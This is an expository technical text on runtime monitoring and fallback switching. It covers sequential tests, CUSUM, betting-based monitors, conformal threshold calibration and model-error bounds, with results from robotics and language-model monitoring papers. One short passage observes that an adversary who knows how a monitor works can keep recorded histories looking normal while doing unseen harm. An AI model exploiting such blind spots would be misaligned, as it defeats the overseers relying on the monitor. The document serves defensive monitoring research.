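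Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, developed for quality control in the 1940s, updates this ratio until it crosses one of two thresholds. The test classifies the run as bad at the upper threshold and good at the lower one. For a false-alarm rate $f$ and a detection rate $d$, the thresholds are approximately $d/f$ and $(1-d)/(1-f)$. With $f$ at 2.3% and $d$ at 90%, they are 39 and 0.10. A test of fixed length would need 158 steps to achieve these rates. Wald's test takes fewer than 110 steps on average if the lens is smeared and about 90 if it is clean, because it stops as soon as the ratio crosses a threshold. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer steps on average in either case.

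A switching scheme must keep monitoring a run after declaring it good, because the lens may get smeared later. It can therefore drop the lower threshold and raise an alarm when the ratio reaches $1/f$. Treating the ratio as a bet shows why this happens in a good run with probability at most $f$. For $f = 2.3\%$, the threshold is about 43, and three errors within the first 28 steps are enough to reach it.

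### How long the evidence takes

The logarithm of the likelihood ratio turns the multiplications into a sum. Its average growth per step in a bad run is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how different the two kinds of observation are:

$$\mathrm{KL} = 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.01} + 0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.99} \approx 0.041.$$

To raise an alarm, the sum has to reach $\ln(1/f)$, so the average delay is roughly

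$$D \approx \frac{\ln(1/f)}{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

Any test that eventually catches every fault has an average delay of at least about 92 steps at a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, and about 167 steps at 0.1%. The real average is somewhat longer, up to 131 steps at the 2.3% rate, because the last error usually carries the ratio past the threshold.

By this formula, each tenfold reduction in the false-alarm rate adds only 56 steps of delay. Weak faults take far longer to detect. If a smeared lens raised the error frequency from 1% to just 2%, the divergence would fall to about 0.004, and the delay at a false-alarm rate of 2.3% would be about 964 steps.

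The formula assumes that the fault starts when the test does. If the lens gets smeared at step 500, the ratio has been falling for 500 steps and needs about 300 more just to recover. In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy called *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum. It adds up the logarithms $\ell_t$ of the single-step ratios but never lets the total fall below zero:

$$W_t = \max(0,\ W_{t-1} + \ell_t), \qquad \text{alarm when } W_t \ge b.$$

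A long good stretch therefore can't build up evidence that delays the detection of a later fault. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM has close to the shortest possible worst-case delay when false alarms are rare, and later work showed that a slight variant is exactly optimal. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives the delay as $|\ln\alpha|/\mathrm{KL}$, where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate per step, defined as the reciprocal of the average time to a false alarm.

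To get a rate per run, one can use an idea that *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Lorden's work, describes. CUSUM is equivalent to starting a new one-sided test at every step and raising an alarm when any of them does. With 1,000 starting points, each test must have a false-alarm rate of at most $f/1000$ to guarantee a total of at most $f$. The delay is then

$$D \approx \frac{\ln(1000/f)}{\mathrm{KL}},$$

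or about 259 steps at 2.3%. Not knowing when the fault starts thus adds up to 167 steps. The calculation is cautious, because neighbouring tests use mostly the same data and tend to raise false alarms together.

### What the delay costs

If every step of delay loses $c$ points, the formula gives the loss before the alarm. Suppose the lens is smeared from the start in a share $p$ of runs, and a false alarm loses $L$ points. The average loss per run is then about

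$$p\,c\,\frac{\ln(1/f)}{\mathrm{KL}} + (1-p)\,f\,L,$$

and it is smallest when

$$f = \frac{p\,c}{(1-p)\,L\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

In the thousand-run example, 1% of runs were bad and a false alarm lost 20 points. If a good run earns 100 points over 1,000 steps, a fault that stops all earnings loses 0.1 points per step. The best false-alarm rate is then about 0.12%. Allowing a rate of 2.3% instead of 0.1% would shorten the delay by 75 steps and save 7.5 points in the 1% of runs that are bad, but it would lose 20 points in another 2.2% of good runs. The average return would fall by about 0.36 points. The best false-alarm rate can therefore be far below the break-even rate, which is only the highest rate worth tolerating.

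The best rate rises when a false alarm does less harm or a fault does more damage. As $L$ approaches zero, the best choice is to raise an alarm at once, which agrees with the view that an optimal fallback makes false alarms harmless.

Real monitors can be much slower than the theoretical minimum. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, studied how soon a monitor that receives 33 measurements per token can detect that a language model has begun to make things up. Itkin calculated a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens when false alarms average one per 100 tokens. At that rate, the better detectors caught fewer than a third of the hallucinations and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch them. Counting the missed ones, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

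According to Itkin's analysis, the detector's learned score used less than a quarter of the information in the measurements. The minimum may also be too low, because Itkin computed it by treating the measurements as independent and normally distributed, and a CUSUM detector built on the same assumption took 41 tokens. Even this performance required a false-alarm rate that few users would accept. The texts averaged about 120 tokens, so limiting false alarms to 1% of accurate texts would require a per-token rate about a hundred times lower.

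### Betting that the run is bad

Some methods, such as Bubeck and Slivkins's consistency conditions, limit false alarms by making each check so strict that a good run rarely fails any of them by chance. Many recent monitors instead treat evidence as winnings in a betting game. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets before each step on what will happen next. The odds are set so that, in a good run, no bet can increase its wealth on average. Statisticians call this record of wealth a *test supermartingale*, the most common kind of *e-process*. The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches $1/f$.

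*Ville's inequality*, named after the French mathematician Jean Ville, bounds the false alarms:

$$\Pr(\text{wealth ever reaches } 1/f \text{ in a good run}) \le f.$$

To see why, suppose the monitor stops betting once its wealth reaches $1/f$. Its average wealth over all good runs can't rise above 1, but if more than a share $f$ of those runs reached $1/f$, they alone would bring the average above $f \times 1/f = 1$. This holds for runs of any length, so the monitor can check at every step and still raise a false alarm on at most a share $f$ of good runs.

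The likelihood ratio is the wealth from one particular bet. In the robot example, this bet multiplies the monitor's wealth by 5 after an error and by about 0.96 otherwise. The average multiplier is exactly 1 when the lens is clean, so Ville's inequality justifies the threshold of $1/f$. If the start of the fault is unknown, the monitor can divide its wealth into 1,000 parts and begin betting with a new part at each step. The part that starts with the fault has to grow by a factor 1,000 times as large, which gives the same delay of 259 steps as the CUSUM argument.

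A good bet has to make wealth grow over many steps, which a high average payoff doesn't guarantee. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent walks along a line of cells. The agent's model predicts that a step to the right succeeds between 65% and 85% of the time, but a wind from the left raises the actual rate to 95%. Suppose the agent always tries to go right. A bet that multiplies wealth by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a slip is fair under every probability the model allows. In the wind, the logarithm of wealth grows by about 0.045 per step, so wealth reaches 20, the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5%, after about 67 steps. Another fair bet multiplies wealth by 1.18 after a success and by 0 after a slip. Its average payoff in the wind is higher, but the first slip reduces wealth to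 zero.

Kurečka and colleagues study models like this one, which allow a range of probabilities at each step. They prove that for every monitor that keeps false alarms below $f$, there is a betting monitor that also keeps them below $f$ and never raises its alarm later than the original monitor does, but finding the right bets is difficult.

### Learning which bets to make

In a version with 13 cells where the agent mostly tries to go left, a monitor that knew the wind in advance would need about 130 steps on average. One that had to learn each transition probability separately needed about 2,100. It relearned the wind in every cell, although the wind was the same everywhere.

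Kurečka and colleagues reduced this to about 350 steps by giving the monitor the agent's position and a simple formula for its bets, so that what it learned in one cell helped in the others. With the formula's best setting chosen in advance, the monitor needed about 175 steps. It can start betting without knowing that setting by dividing its wealth among 300 randomly chosen settings, and those whose bets do well soon hold most of the wealth.

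The researchers also tested 925 combinations of environments and models, with 300 runs of 10,000 steps each. In the 148 combinations where the model was correct or its range included the truth, the monitors' false-alarm rates all stayed below the permitted 5%. The researchers measured missed faults on the runs where a monitor that knew the true probabilities raised an alarm. Their general method, without information about position, missed 5.0% of these runs, while the method that learned each transition separately missed 21.5%.

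What a monitor measures can matter more than how long it runs. Another type of monitor checked only how well each outcome matched the predicted probabilities. The wind made steps to the right succeed more often and steps to the left succeed less often by the same amount. When the agent went left and right equally often, the two effects cancelled, so this monitor couldn't detect the wind however long it ran.

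*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a simulation of a building's heating. The fault mattered only in some of the building's states. Monitors that gave all past observations equal weight, or gave more weight to recent ones, raised no alarm in any of the 50 runs. A monitor that gave more weight to observations from similar states caught the fault in all 50.

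Weak faults were also hard to catch. When Giacobbe and colleagues reduced a controller's output by 5%, each of their three monitors caught the fault in fewer than half of the 50 runs, although the fault was present at every step. When they reduced it by 20%, all three caught it every time, with median delays of 1,349 to 2,264 observations. Their theoretical limit on the delay grows with the inverse square of the fault's strength, so a fault half as strong may take about four times as long to detect.

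### Evidence against a safety proof

In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) use bets to check a safety proof while the system runs. A *barrier certificate* assigns every state a nonnegative number that is at least 1 in every unsafe state and never rises on average from one step to the next. By Ville's inequality, a system that starts in a state with the number 0.01 has at most a 1% chance of ever becoming unsafe. But a certificate learned from data may be wrong, or the world may change after training, so the monitor bets that the number will rise.

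Cao and colleagues tested the monitor on a system with a valid certificate, using 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting states. The permitted false-alarm rate was 5%, but from the worst starting state, the monitor raised a false alarm in 0.9% of runs. On a second valid system, it raised no false alarms.

Two other monitors varied the threshold over the run. A patient monitor starts at about 55 times the usual threshold and gradually lowers it to the usual level, which reduced the worst false-alarm rate to 0.1% but delayed true alarms. An impatient monitor starts at about 37% of the usual threshold and raises it. Its false-alarm rate could in theory reach 13.6%, and the worst observed rate was 3.5%.

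The impatient version did best on a simulated robot arm controlled by a neural network. The researchers introduced faults such as rotated motion commands or a constant push on the hand, and the arm stopped if the monitor raised an alarm. Without stopping, the arm left its safe workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. Stopping reduced this to 19 with the impatient version, 40 with the usual threshold and 65 with the patient version. There were no alarms in runs without a fault, although the theory allowed a rate of up to 27%. In some cases, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence.

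Stopping made the arm safer but didn't help it finish its task, which it completed in 5.6% of the faulty runs with the stop and 6.7% without it. In another simulated system, a disturbance made the certificate invalid, and the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, although none of the runs became unsafe. These alarms correctly detected that the certificate no longer applied, but stopping prevented no harm.

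### Monitoring language models

Nobody can write down the odds of a good run for a language model, so researchers have to estimate them from examples. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) starts with a second model that scores each step of an agent's work. It then uses a few hundred finished runs to estimate how much more likely a sequence of scores is in runs that end in failure than in runs that end in success.

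Ville's inequality no longer guarantees the false-alarm rate, because it requires exact odds. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore set the threshold using successful runs that they didn't use for the estimate. They record the highest value each run reaches and choose a threshold that few of those values exceed, so the false-alarm rate is per run.

One test on HotPotQA questions allowed a false-alarm rate of 40%. The paper's method flagged 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones. Using the second model's scores directly flagged 84% of failing runs but also 60% of successful ones. A 40% rate is far too high for most switches, since the break-even rate for unnecessary resets is a few percent or less. Guaranteeing a lower rate takes more data. With the paper's settings, a rate of 2.3% requires at least 291 successful runs just to set the threshold, and a rate of 0.1% requires more than 10,000.

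Schirmer and colleagues compared their simple threshold monitors with two versions of E-valuator on mathematical solutions. One version of E-valuator exceeded the permitted false alarm rate at the 5% and 10% levels when it monitored the weaker of two language models. The other version and the threshold monitors stayed within the limits.

The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of monitor. With a permitted false-alarm rate of 30%, the monitors caught more than 90% of wrong solutions when they used a model trained to check mathematical steps, but only about half when they used the language model's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no extra computation to obtain.

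### What no monitor can see

There is also a limit that better bets and better estimates can't overcome. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of histories in good runs and $P_1$ the distribution in bad ones, with the monitor's alarms disconnected. The *total variation distance* between them is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of histories:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \max_A \left|P_1(A) - P_0(A)\right|.$$

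The histories that trigger a given monitor form one such set, with probability $d$ in bad runs and $f$ in good ones. So $d - f$ can't exceed the distance, and

$$f + (1-d) \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}.$$

The false-alarm rate and the miss rate therefore add up to at least $1-\mathrm{TV}$. If good and bad runs produce the same distribution of histories, $\mathrm{TV}$ is zero and no monitor can do better than chance.

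In the lens example, the distance after 20 steps is about 0.46, so no monitor can bring the sum of the two rates below 54% by then. After 100 steps, the distance is about 0.80 and the sum can't be below 20%.

One consolation is that a fault that leaves almost no trace in the history can't have much effect on a return calculated from that history. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 100. The statement "the return is above 60" describes a set of histories, so its probability can differ between good and bad runs by at most $\mathrm{TV}$. The same is true for every other level from 0 to 100. The expected return is the area under the curve of these probabilities, so it can differ by at most 100 times $\mathrm{TV}$. In general,

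$$\left|\mathbb{E}_1[\text{return}] - \mathbb{E}_0[\text{return}]\right| \le \mathrm{TV} \times (\text{highest return} - \text{lowest return}).$$

If the distance is 1%, the fault changes the expected return by at most one point out of 100, so even a perfect monitor would raise the return very little by catching it.

This applies to the full history, but a monitor may use only part of it. In Kurečka and colleagues' example, the wind that one of the monitors could never detect would still blow the agent off course and might greatly reduce its return. The history also covers only what the agent did, so it may contain no trace of a change that affects only actions the agent never tries.

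The bound can fail completely when the harm goes unrecorded. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) describes an aircraft approaching a runway with vehicles on it. Safety depends on where the vehicles really are, but the monitor has only the cameras' estimates of their positions. Likewise, a delivery robot might damage a garden wall without any of its sensors detecting it. Its recorded history and calculated return would then be the same as in a good run.

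Delayed harm causes a similar problem. A cracked axle may have no effect on the robot's driving until it breaks at step 500 and throws the robot into traffic. The complete histories of good and bad runs are then easy to tell apart, but the histories up to step 499 are identical, and by step 500 it is too late to switch. A switching scheme depends on the distance between good and bad histories at the last moment when switching would still help, and the bound does not cover returns after that moment.

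The bound is also weak when the worst outcome is extremely bad. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of a million points, a distance of 0.01% still allows the expected return to fall by about 100 points. Detection rates measured on accidental faults may not apply to an opponent who knows how the monitor works, because the opponent can try to keep the recorded history looking normal while doing harm that it doesn't show.

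## How finite data weakens the promise of an optimal fallback

An optimal fallback would make false alarms harmless, but a designer usually has only a policy that is optimal in a model estimated from recorded trips. How far it falls short of the true optimum depends on how much data went into the model and which situations the data came from.

### From an error in the model to a loss of return

Suppose the world has a finite number of states, each of which captures everything in the history that matters for the future. Rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can earn more than $1/(1-\gamma)$. Let $P(s' \mid s,a)$ be the true probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $\hat P$ the model's estimate. The model error $\varepsilon$ is a limit on the total difference between the two:

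$$\sum_{s'} \left|\hat P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\right| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

If a wheel slips 5% of the time and the model's estimate is 6%, the total difference is 0.02, because the model is off by 0.01 for slipping and 0.01 for not slipping.

The *simulation lemma*, which dates from work on exploration by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, turns this error into an error in value. Let $V$ be a policy's true value and $\hat V$ its value in the model. Each equals the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the average value of the next state. Subtracting one from the other gives

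$$V - \hat V = \gamma\,(P-\hat P)\,V + \gamma\,\hat P\,(V-\hat V).$$

The first term is the effect of one mistaken step. The model puts at most $\varepsilon/2$ of the probability on the wrong states, and no two states differ in value by more than $1/(1-\gamma)$. The second term covers the later steps and is at most $\gamma$ times the largest error in any state. If $E$ is that largest error, then

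$$E \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)} + \gamma E, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

A planner can go wrong twice. It may undervalue the best policy by $E$ and overvalue the policy it chooses by $E$, so the planned policy loses at most

$$2E \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the loss is at most 1.8 points out of a possible 10. The horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ enters squared because, over a longer horizon, the model can be wrong at more steps and each error affects more later rewards. Reward errors matter less. In the version of the lemma in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), a reward error of $\varepsilon_R$ adds only $\varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$ to $E$.

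With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same $\varepsilon$ gives a maximum loss of 198 points out of a possible 100, which is useless. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain that the usual proof lets the model misplace a fresh 1% of the probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. They track how much the true and predicted distributions still overlap, which is at least $(1-\varepsilon/2)^t$ after $t$ steps. This gives

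$$E \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon/2)},$$

and they prove that no smaller limit holds in general. For $\gamma = 0.99$, it reduces the largest error in value from 99 points to about 50. For $\gamma = 0.9$, the improvement is small, from 0.90 to 0.83.

Even with the better bound, a planner could lose nearly all the available reward at the longer horizon. Suppose one option actually earns 1 point per step forever, but the model gives it a 1% chance per step of getting stuck and earning nothing more. Another option actually earns 0.01 points per step forever, but the model gives it a 1% chance per step of reaching a state that earns 1 point per step forever. Both have an estimated value of about 50 points, so the planner may pick the second and earn 1 point instead of 100. Model errors are rarely this harmful, but planning makes harmful ones more likely to affect the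 choice, because the planner looks for the policy with the highest estimated value and so tends to pick one whose value is overestimated.

### What the error means for a switching scheme

The lemma holds in every state, including whatever state the base policy is in when the alarm goes off. The planned fallback is therefore always within $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ of the optimum, and the value identity gives

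$$V(\text{switched}) \ge V(\pi) - \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^\tau;\ \tau<\infty\right].$$

The last factor is at most the share of runs with an alarm. Suppose 1% of runs are bad, the monitor detects 90% of them, and the false-alarm rate is 2%. Then 2.9% of runs raise an alarm, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$ the scheme loses at most about $0.029 \times 1.8 \approx 0.05$ points out of 10 compared with the base policy. If every alarm came at step 20, discounting would reduce the maximum loss to about 0.006 points.

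More than two thirds of these alarms are false, but true alarms count too, since a badly planned fallback can make a faulty run worse. If the monitor flagged every run at the start, the possible loss would be the full 1.8 points. The false-alarm rate therefore matters again when the fallback is planned from data, and it matters more the worse the model is. The bound limits the loss from switching but leaves out any gains, so it doesn't show that switching is worthwhile.

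### How much data this takes

To estimate the probabilities, the designer can try each action in each state $n$ times and count where it leads. *Weissman's inequality*, which *On the Concentration of Empirical Means on the Simplex* (2026) presents as the direct bound on the error of such counts, gives for $S$ possible next states

$$\Pr\left(\text{error} \ge \varepsilon\right) \le (2^S-2)\,e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

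Take 10 states and 2 actions, which make 20 state-action pairs. To be 95% sure that all 20 estimates are good enough, the designer can allow each a 0.25% chance of failing. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$,

$$n \ge \frac{2}{0.02^2}\,\ln\frac{2^{10}-2}{0.0025} \approx 65{,}000,$$

or about 1.3 million recorded steps in total. With 100 states, the number rises to about 390,000 per pair and 78 million in total. A longer horizon is worse. If $\gamma$ were 0.99, limiting the loss to the same 18% of the maximum return would take about 7.8 million samples per pair, even with only 10 states.

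These figures are pessimistic because the inequality covers the hardest case. If an action leads to one state 95% of the time and to a single other state otherwise, about 4,300 samples give the same accuracy and confidence. But a delivery robot on a pavement has far more than 10 states, and nobody can list them all.

### Data are scarcest where the fallback acts

The calculation assumes equally good data for every state and action, but recorded trips mostly show the base policy driving in ordinary conditions. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the simulation lemma that accounts for this. In that version, the error in a policy's estimated value has two parts: the model's error on the kind of data it was trained on, and the difference between the policy being evaluated and the policy that collected the data. The second part is large for a fallback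 because it is designed to act differently from the base policy.

Suppose that on one step in 10,000, a robot is half off the kerb with traffic approaching. To collect 65,000 samples of that position, it would have to drive for 650 million steps, which is more than 20 years at one step per second. Those samples would still cover only the actions that the base policy chooses there. With 100 samples, Weissman's inequality guarantees only that the error is below 0.51, and the limit on the fallback's loss becomes 46 points, which is uninformative because at most 10 points can be lost.

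The fault may also change the probabilities. If a robot's brake has worn out, data from a million stops with a good brake is little help in predicting how far the robot will now roll. More data from good runs can't reduce the error this causes.

Finite data favours fallbacks whose success depends on few facts. To stop in place, a robot needs a good model of its brakes and immediate surroundings, but to plan the best route home it needs a model of the whole neighbourhood. The planned route may be better on average, but far more of its value depends on guesses.

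### Setting the threshold from recorded runs

Choosing an alarm threshold takes much less data than estimating a model, because the designer needs only one number. Many robot monitors now use *conformal prediction* for this. The designer records $n$ good runs with the alarms disconnected, notes the highest score the monitor gave in each, and sorts these scores. The threshold is the $k$-th smallest, where

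$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-f) \rceil.$$

The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means that the recorded runs and the next good run are equally likely to occur in any order. The next good run's highest score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to $n+1$. With 99 recorded runs and a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, $k$ is 95, and a new good run triggers an alarm only if its highest score is among the top 5 of 100. The guarantee holds however good the score is and however the scores are distributed, but a useless score detects few faults.

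Since $k$ can't exceed $n$, the method needs at least $1/f - 1$ good runs. That is 19 for a rate of 5%, 43 for 2.3% and 999 for 0.1%.

Using one score per run makes the guarantee hold for the whole run, even though scores at neighbouring steps are strongly correlated. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) calibrates on full runs for this reason, and its guarantee limits the chance that a successful run triggers any false alarm. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls a single threshold based on the highest score simple but conservative, and also constructs a threshold that varies over the run. A varying threshold can be lower when good runs normally have low scores, so it can catch some faults sooner.

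The promised false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of runs the designer might have recorded. With 19 runs, the threshold is the highest score among them, and there is a 13.5% chance that the actual rate is above 10%. A designer who wants to be 95% sure that a threshold set at the highest score keeps the rate at or below 5% needs 59 runs.

Small approximations matter when there are few runs. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses the plain percentile of the recorded scores, without the $n+1$ correction, so it treats its false-alarm level as approximate. With 20 runs and a target of 5%, the plain percentile would be the 19th-lowest score, which new good runs exceed about 9.5% of the time. *ReAP* (2026) also has no guarantee for its robot monitor with a finite number of runs, so it measures false alarms on separate test runs.

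Exchangeability is the harder condition to meet. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that changes in the surroundings, the operator's behaviour, worn hardware or drifting sensors can all invalidate the guarantee. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates on tasks the robot has practised and then applies the threshold to new ones, where exchangeability holds only approximately. Using the calibrated number can also change what happens next. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) calibrates safety margins that change how a car drives, so it reports 170 safe episodes out of 180 as a measurement, not a guarantee. A one-way switch avoids this last problem as long as the monitor doesn't affect the run before the alarm.

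The same method can limit missed alarms if the designer has recordings of dangerous situations. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) calibrates a driver-warning system to miss at most 5% of dangerous situations. They find that this takes about 30 dangerous examples, with few false alarms, whereas a standard statistical guarantee would need about 600. They also prove that any rule that only ranks scores must raise many false alarms when it has too few examples. With 9 dangerous examples and a permitted miss rate of 5%, such a rule must raise an alarm in at least half of all safe situations.

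The designer gives up independence between the misses. Each dangerous situation has at most a 5% chance of going unnoticed, but many may be missed at once. This hardly matters to one driver, who may face a single such situation in a lifetime, but at a company with thousands of cars, many warnings could fail on the same foggy morning.

### Planning the recovery before the alarm

A well-calibrated alarm is useless if the fallback can't handle the state in which it takes over. Fallback-Safe MPC, the system that keeps a landing place within a delivery drone's reach, addresses the alarm's calibration and the fallback's starting state together. MPC stands for *model predictive control*, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again.

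Sinha and colleagues assume that a neural network estimates the vehicle's position from camera images and that this estimate may become arbitrarily bad. They also assume that a few simpler sensors, such as a speedometer, always work. The designer specifies in advance how large an error in the camera estimate the controller must tolerate. The designer also specifies a *recovery set*, a set of states in which the vehicle can stay safe without the camera, such as standing on the ground in an open field.

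At every step, the controller then does the following:

1. It computes a normal plan that pursues the task, and a recovery plan that uses only the simple sensors and reaches the recovery set within a fixed number of steps. The recovery plan must work for every disturbance and every camera error within the tolerance.
2. It requires both plans to begin with the same action, and carries out that action.
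3. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the controller follows the rest of the stored recovery plan and then stays in the recovery set for good.

The plans share their first action, so taking it can never make the recovery plan impossible. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road it was not allowed to land on. It slowed down on the near side, where it could still land safely, and crossed only when it found a plan that reached the far side. Another drone, which started looking for a recovery plan only after its camera failed, came down on the road.

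With a large tolerance, the vehicle has to fly more cautiously all the time. Reducing the tolerance causes minor camera errors to count as faults, so the fallback takes over more often.

The proof requires an alarm no later than the first step at which the camera error exceeds the tolerance, so any detection delay counts as a miss. Sinha and colleagues adapt the driver-warning method to this requirement. From each recorded run that contains a fault, they take the monitor's score at that first step, which gives one score per run and avoids the correlations within runs. If there are $m$ such runs and the designer sets the method's risk level to $\delta$, the vehicle stays safe for the whole run with probability at least

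$$1 - \delta - \frac{1}{m+1} - \mathrm{TV},$$

where $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the conditions at the first fault in the recorded runs and in actual use. If that distance is 5%, the guarantee weakens by 5 percentage points. The term disappears if the environment stays the same and the designer records the runs with the same controller, using a supervisor that knows the true position and switches exactly when a fault begins.

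This guarantee limits missed alarms but not false ones. A monitor that always raises an alarm would meet it, so only a test can show whether the vehicle still gets its work done.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway. They trained its vision network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then tested the aircraft in rain, snow and at night. The aircraft had to stay within six metres of the centre line, and its fallback was to brake to a stop. After 100 calibration runs, they made 900 test runs. The share of missed alarms stayed below the theoretical limit at every setting, and the method raised almost no false alarms even when the permitted risk was only 5%. At a permitted risk of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway.

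More than 80% of the runs that the fallback stopped would otherwise have failed. In most of the others, the camera estimate had become too inaccurate, but the aircraft would have stayed on the runway anyway. Stopping kept these runs from being completed, even though the alarms were correct. Letting the aircraft resume when the camera recovers might partly solve this, but the method doesn't allow a switch back.

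The calibration also needs more than $1/\delta - 1$ recorded runs with faults. A designer who expects rain can record runs in it, but for a fault nobody has foreseen, the distance between recorded and actual conditions may be close to 1, which would make the guarantee useless.

### Fallbacks chosen during the run

Two later systems from the same research group try to handle unforeseen situations. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) use a language model to choose among several recovery sets. A fast detector first flags anything unlike the robot's past experience. The language model then assesses whether it is dangerous and, if so, selects a recovery set. Because this takes time, their system, AESOP, plans recovery routes that are identical until the answer is due, so every option remains open. In 500 simulated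 drone flights with an assumed delay of up to 1.5 seconds, AESOP always reached the chosen set. Fallback-Safe MPC, which ignores the delay, did so in 23% of flights.

AESOP also makes many false alarms less disruptive, because the drone resumes its task after a short delay if the language model classifies the anomaly as harmless. On written descriptions of air-taxi flights, GPT-4 chose a fallback for 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones when it reasoned step by step. But in the tests on a real drone's computer, step-by-step answers took 19 seconds on average, much longer than the simulated delay. Faster models would shorten the wait, but the safety proof holds only if the model's response time never exceeds a limit set by the designer.

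*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) drops the fixed list of recovery sets. During normal flight, its system, FORTRESS, uses a model that processes images and text to look for places that fit a general description, such as "empty flat roofs". It also prompts a language model to list possible dangers, such as people nearby or high temperatures. These queries take several seconds each, so the drone stores the answers. After an alarm, it needs about 1.3 seconds to plan a path that avoids everything resembling a listed danger.

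In data from a walking robot in a room under construction, the best version of this check was about 90% accurate, averaged over safe and dangerous scenes. That is good for dangers nobody had programmed in advance, but the plan is safe only with respect to the dangers the check recognises, and no path planner can make up for those it misses. FORTRESS can handle more situations than a hand-drawn landing zone can, but its guarantee in each is weaker.

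### Changes that ordinary data cannot show

The model can also become wrong after years of good data, if the world changes in a way that data from the base policy don't reveal. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, study an operator who computes a policy in a simulator fitted to past data and keeps updating the simulator with new data from the same policy. If a shop orders ten sandwiches a day and sells out, it learns that people want at least ten, but not whether they would now buy twenty. If the simulator estimates each order size separately, its estimate for twenty never changes.

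Their simplest example has two actions, which could be a delivery robot's two routes. The main street always earns the same. The muddy canal path starts out 1 point worse per trip, but improves by 0.01 points with every trip on which the robot stays off it, so after 100 trips it is just as good. A robot that learns only from its own trips never finds out, because nothing changes on the main street. The best fixed plan for trips 0 to 1,000 is to wait until trip 550 and then use the path, which by that time earns 4.5 points more, for the remaining 451 trips. The robot thus misses about 2,030 points. If there were 2,000 trips after the first, it would miss about 9,030. In general, with an improvement of $D$ per trip and equal routes at trip $T_0$, the loss by trip $T$ is at least

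$$D\left(\frac{T+1-T_0}{2}\right)^2 - \frac{D}{4},$$

which grows with the square of the time, however often the robot updates its model.

A fallback has the same problem, because its emergency manoeuvres are actions the base policy hardly ever takes. Scaffolding could block the planned escape route for months without appearing in the data. The model's error after an alarm would grow while its error on ordinary trips stayed at zero.

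Ordinary data can sometimes reveal such a change indirectly. If all the escape routes get icy together, slipping on the main street is evidence that the others are icy too. Parikh and colleagues work out when such evidence is enough. The operator has to know how each hidden condition affects every action, and the actions in use have to distinguish the conditions well enough to show which action is now best.

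### The price of finding out

Without such knowledge, someone has to try the other actions, and this costs something even if nothing has changed. Parikh and colleagues prove a lower limit on the price. Suppose that a possible change affects only actions the current policy never takes, and that in an unchanged world each use of such an action loses at least $p_{\min}$ points. Let $d$ be the probability of detecting the change if it has happened and $f$ the probability of a false detection if it hasn't. Then

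$$\text{expected loss when nothing has changed} \ \ge\ p_{\min}\,(d-f).$$

The changed and unchanged worlds produce the same records until someone tries one of the affected actions, so only runs with at least one such trial can make $d$ larger than $f$. Every trial loses at least $p_{\min}$. If a trial loses 2 points, detecting 90% of changes with a false-alarm rate of 2.3% means losing at least 1.75 points on average in a world where nothing has changed. The actual loss is usually larger, because one trial is rarely enough to tell the two worlds apart. This limit applies to any rule for reading the data.

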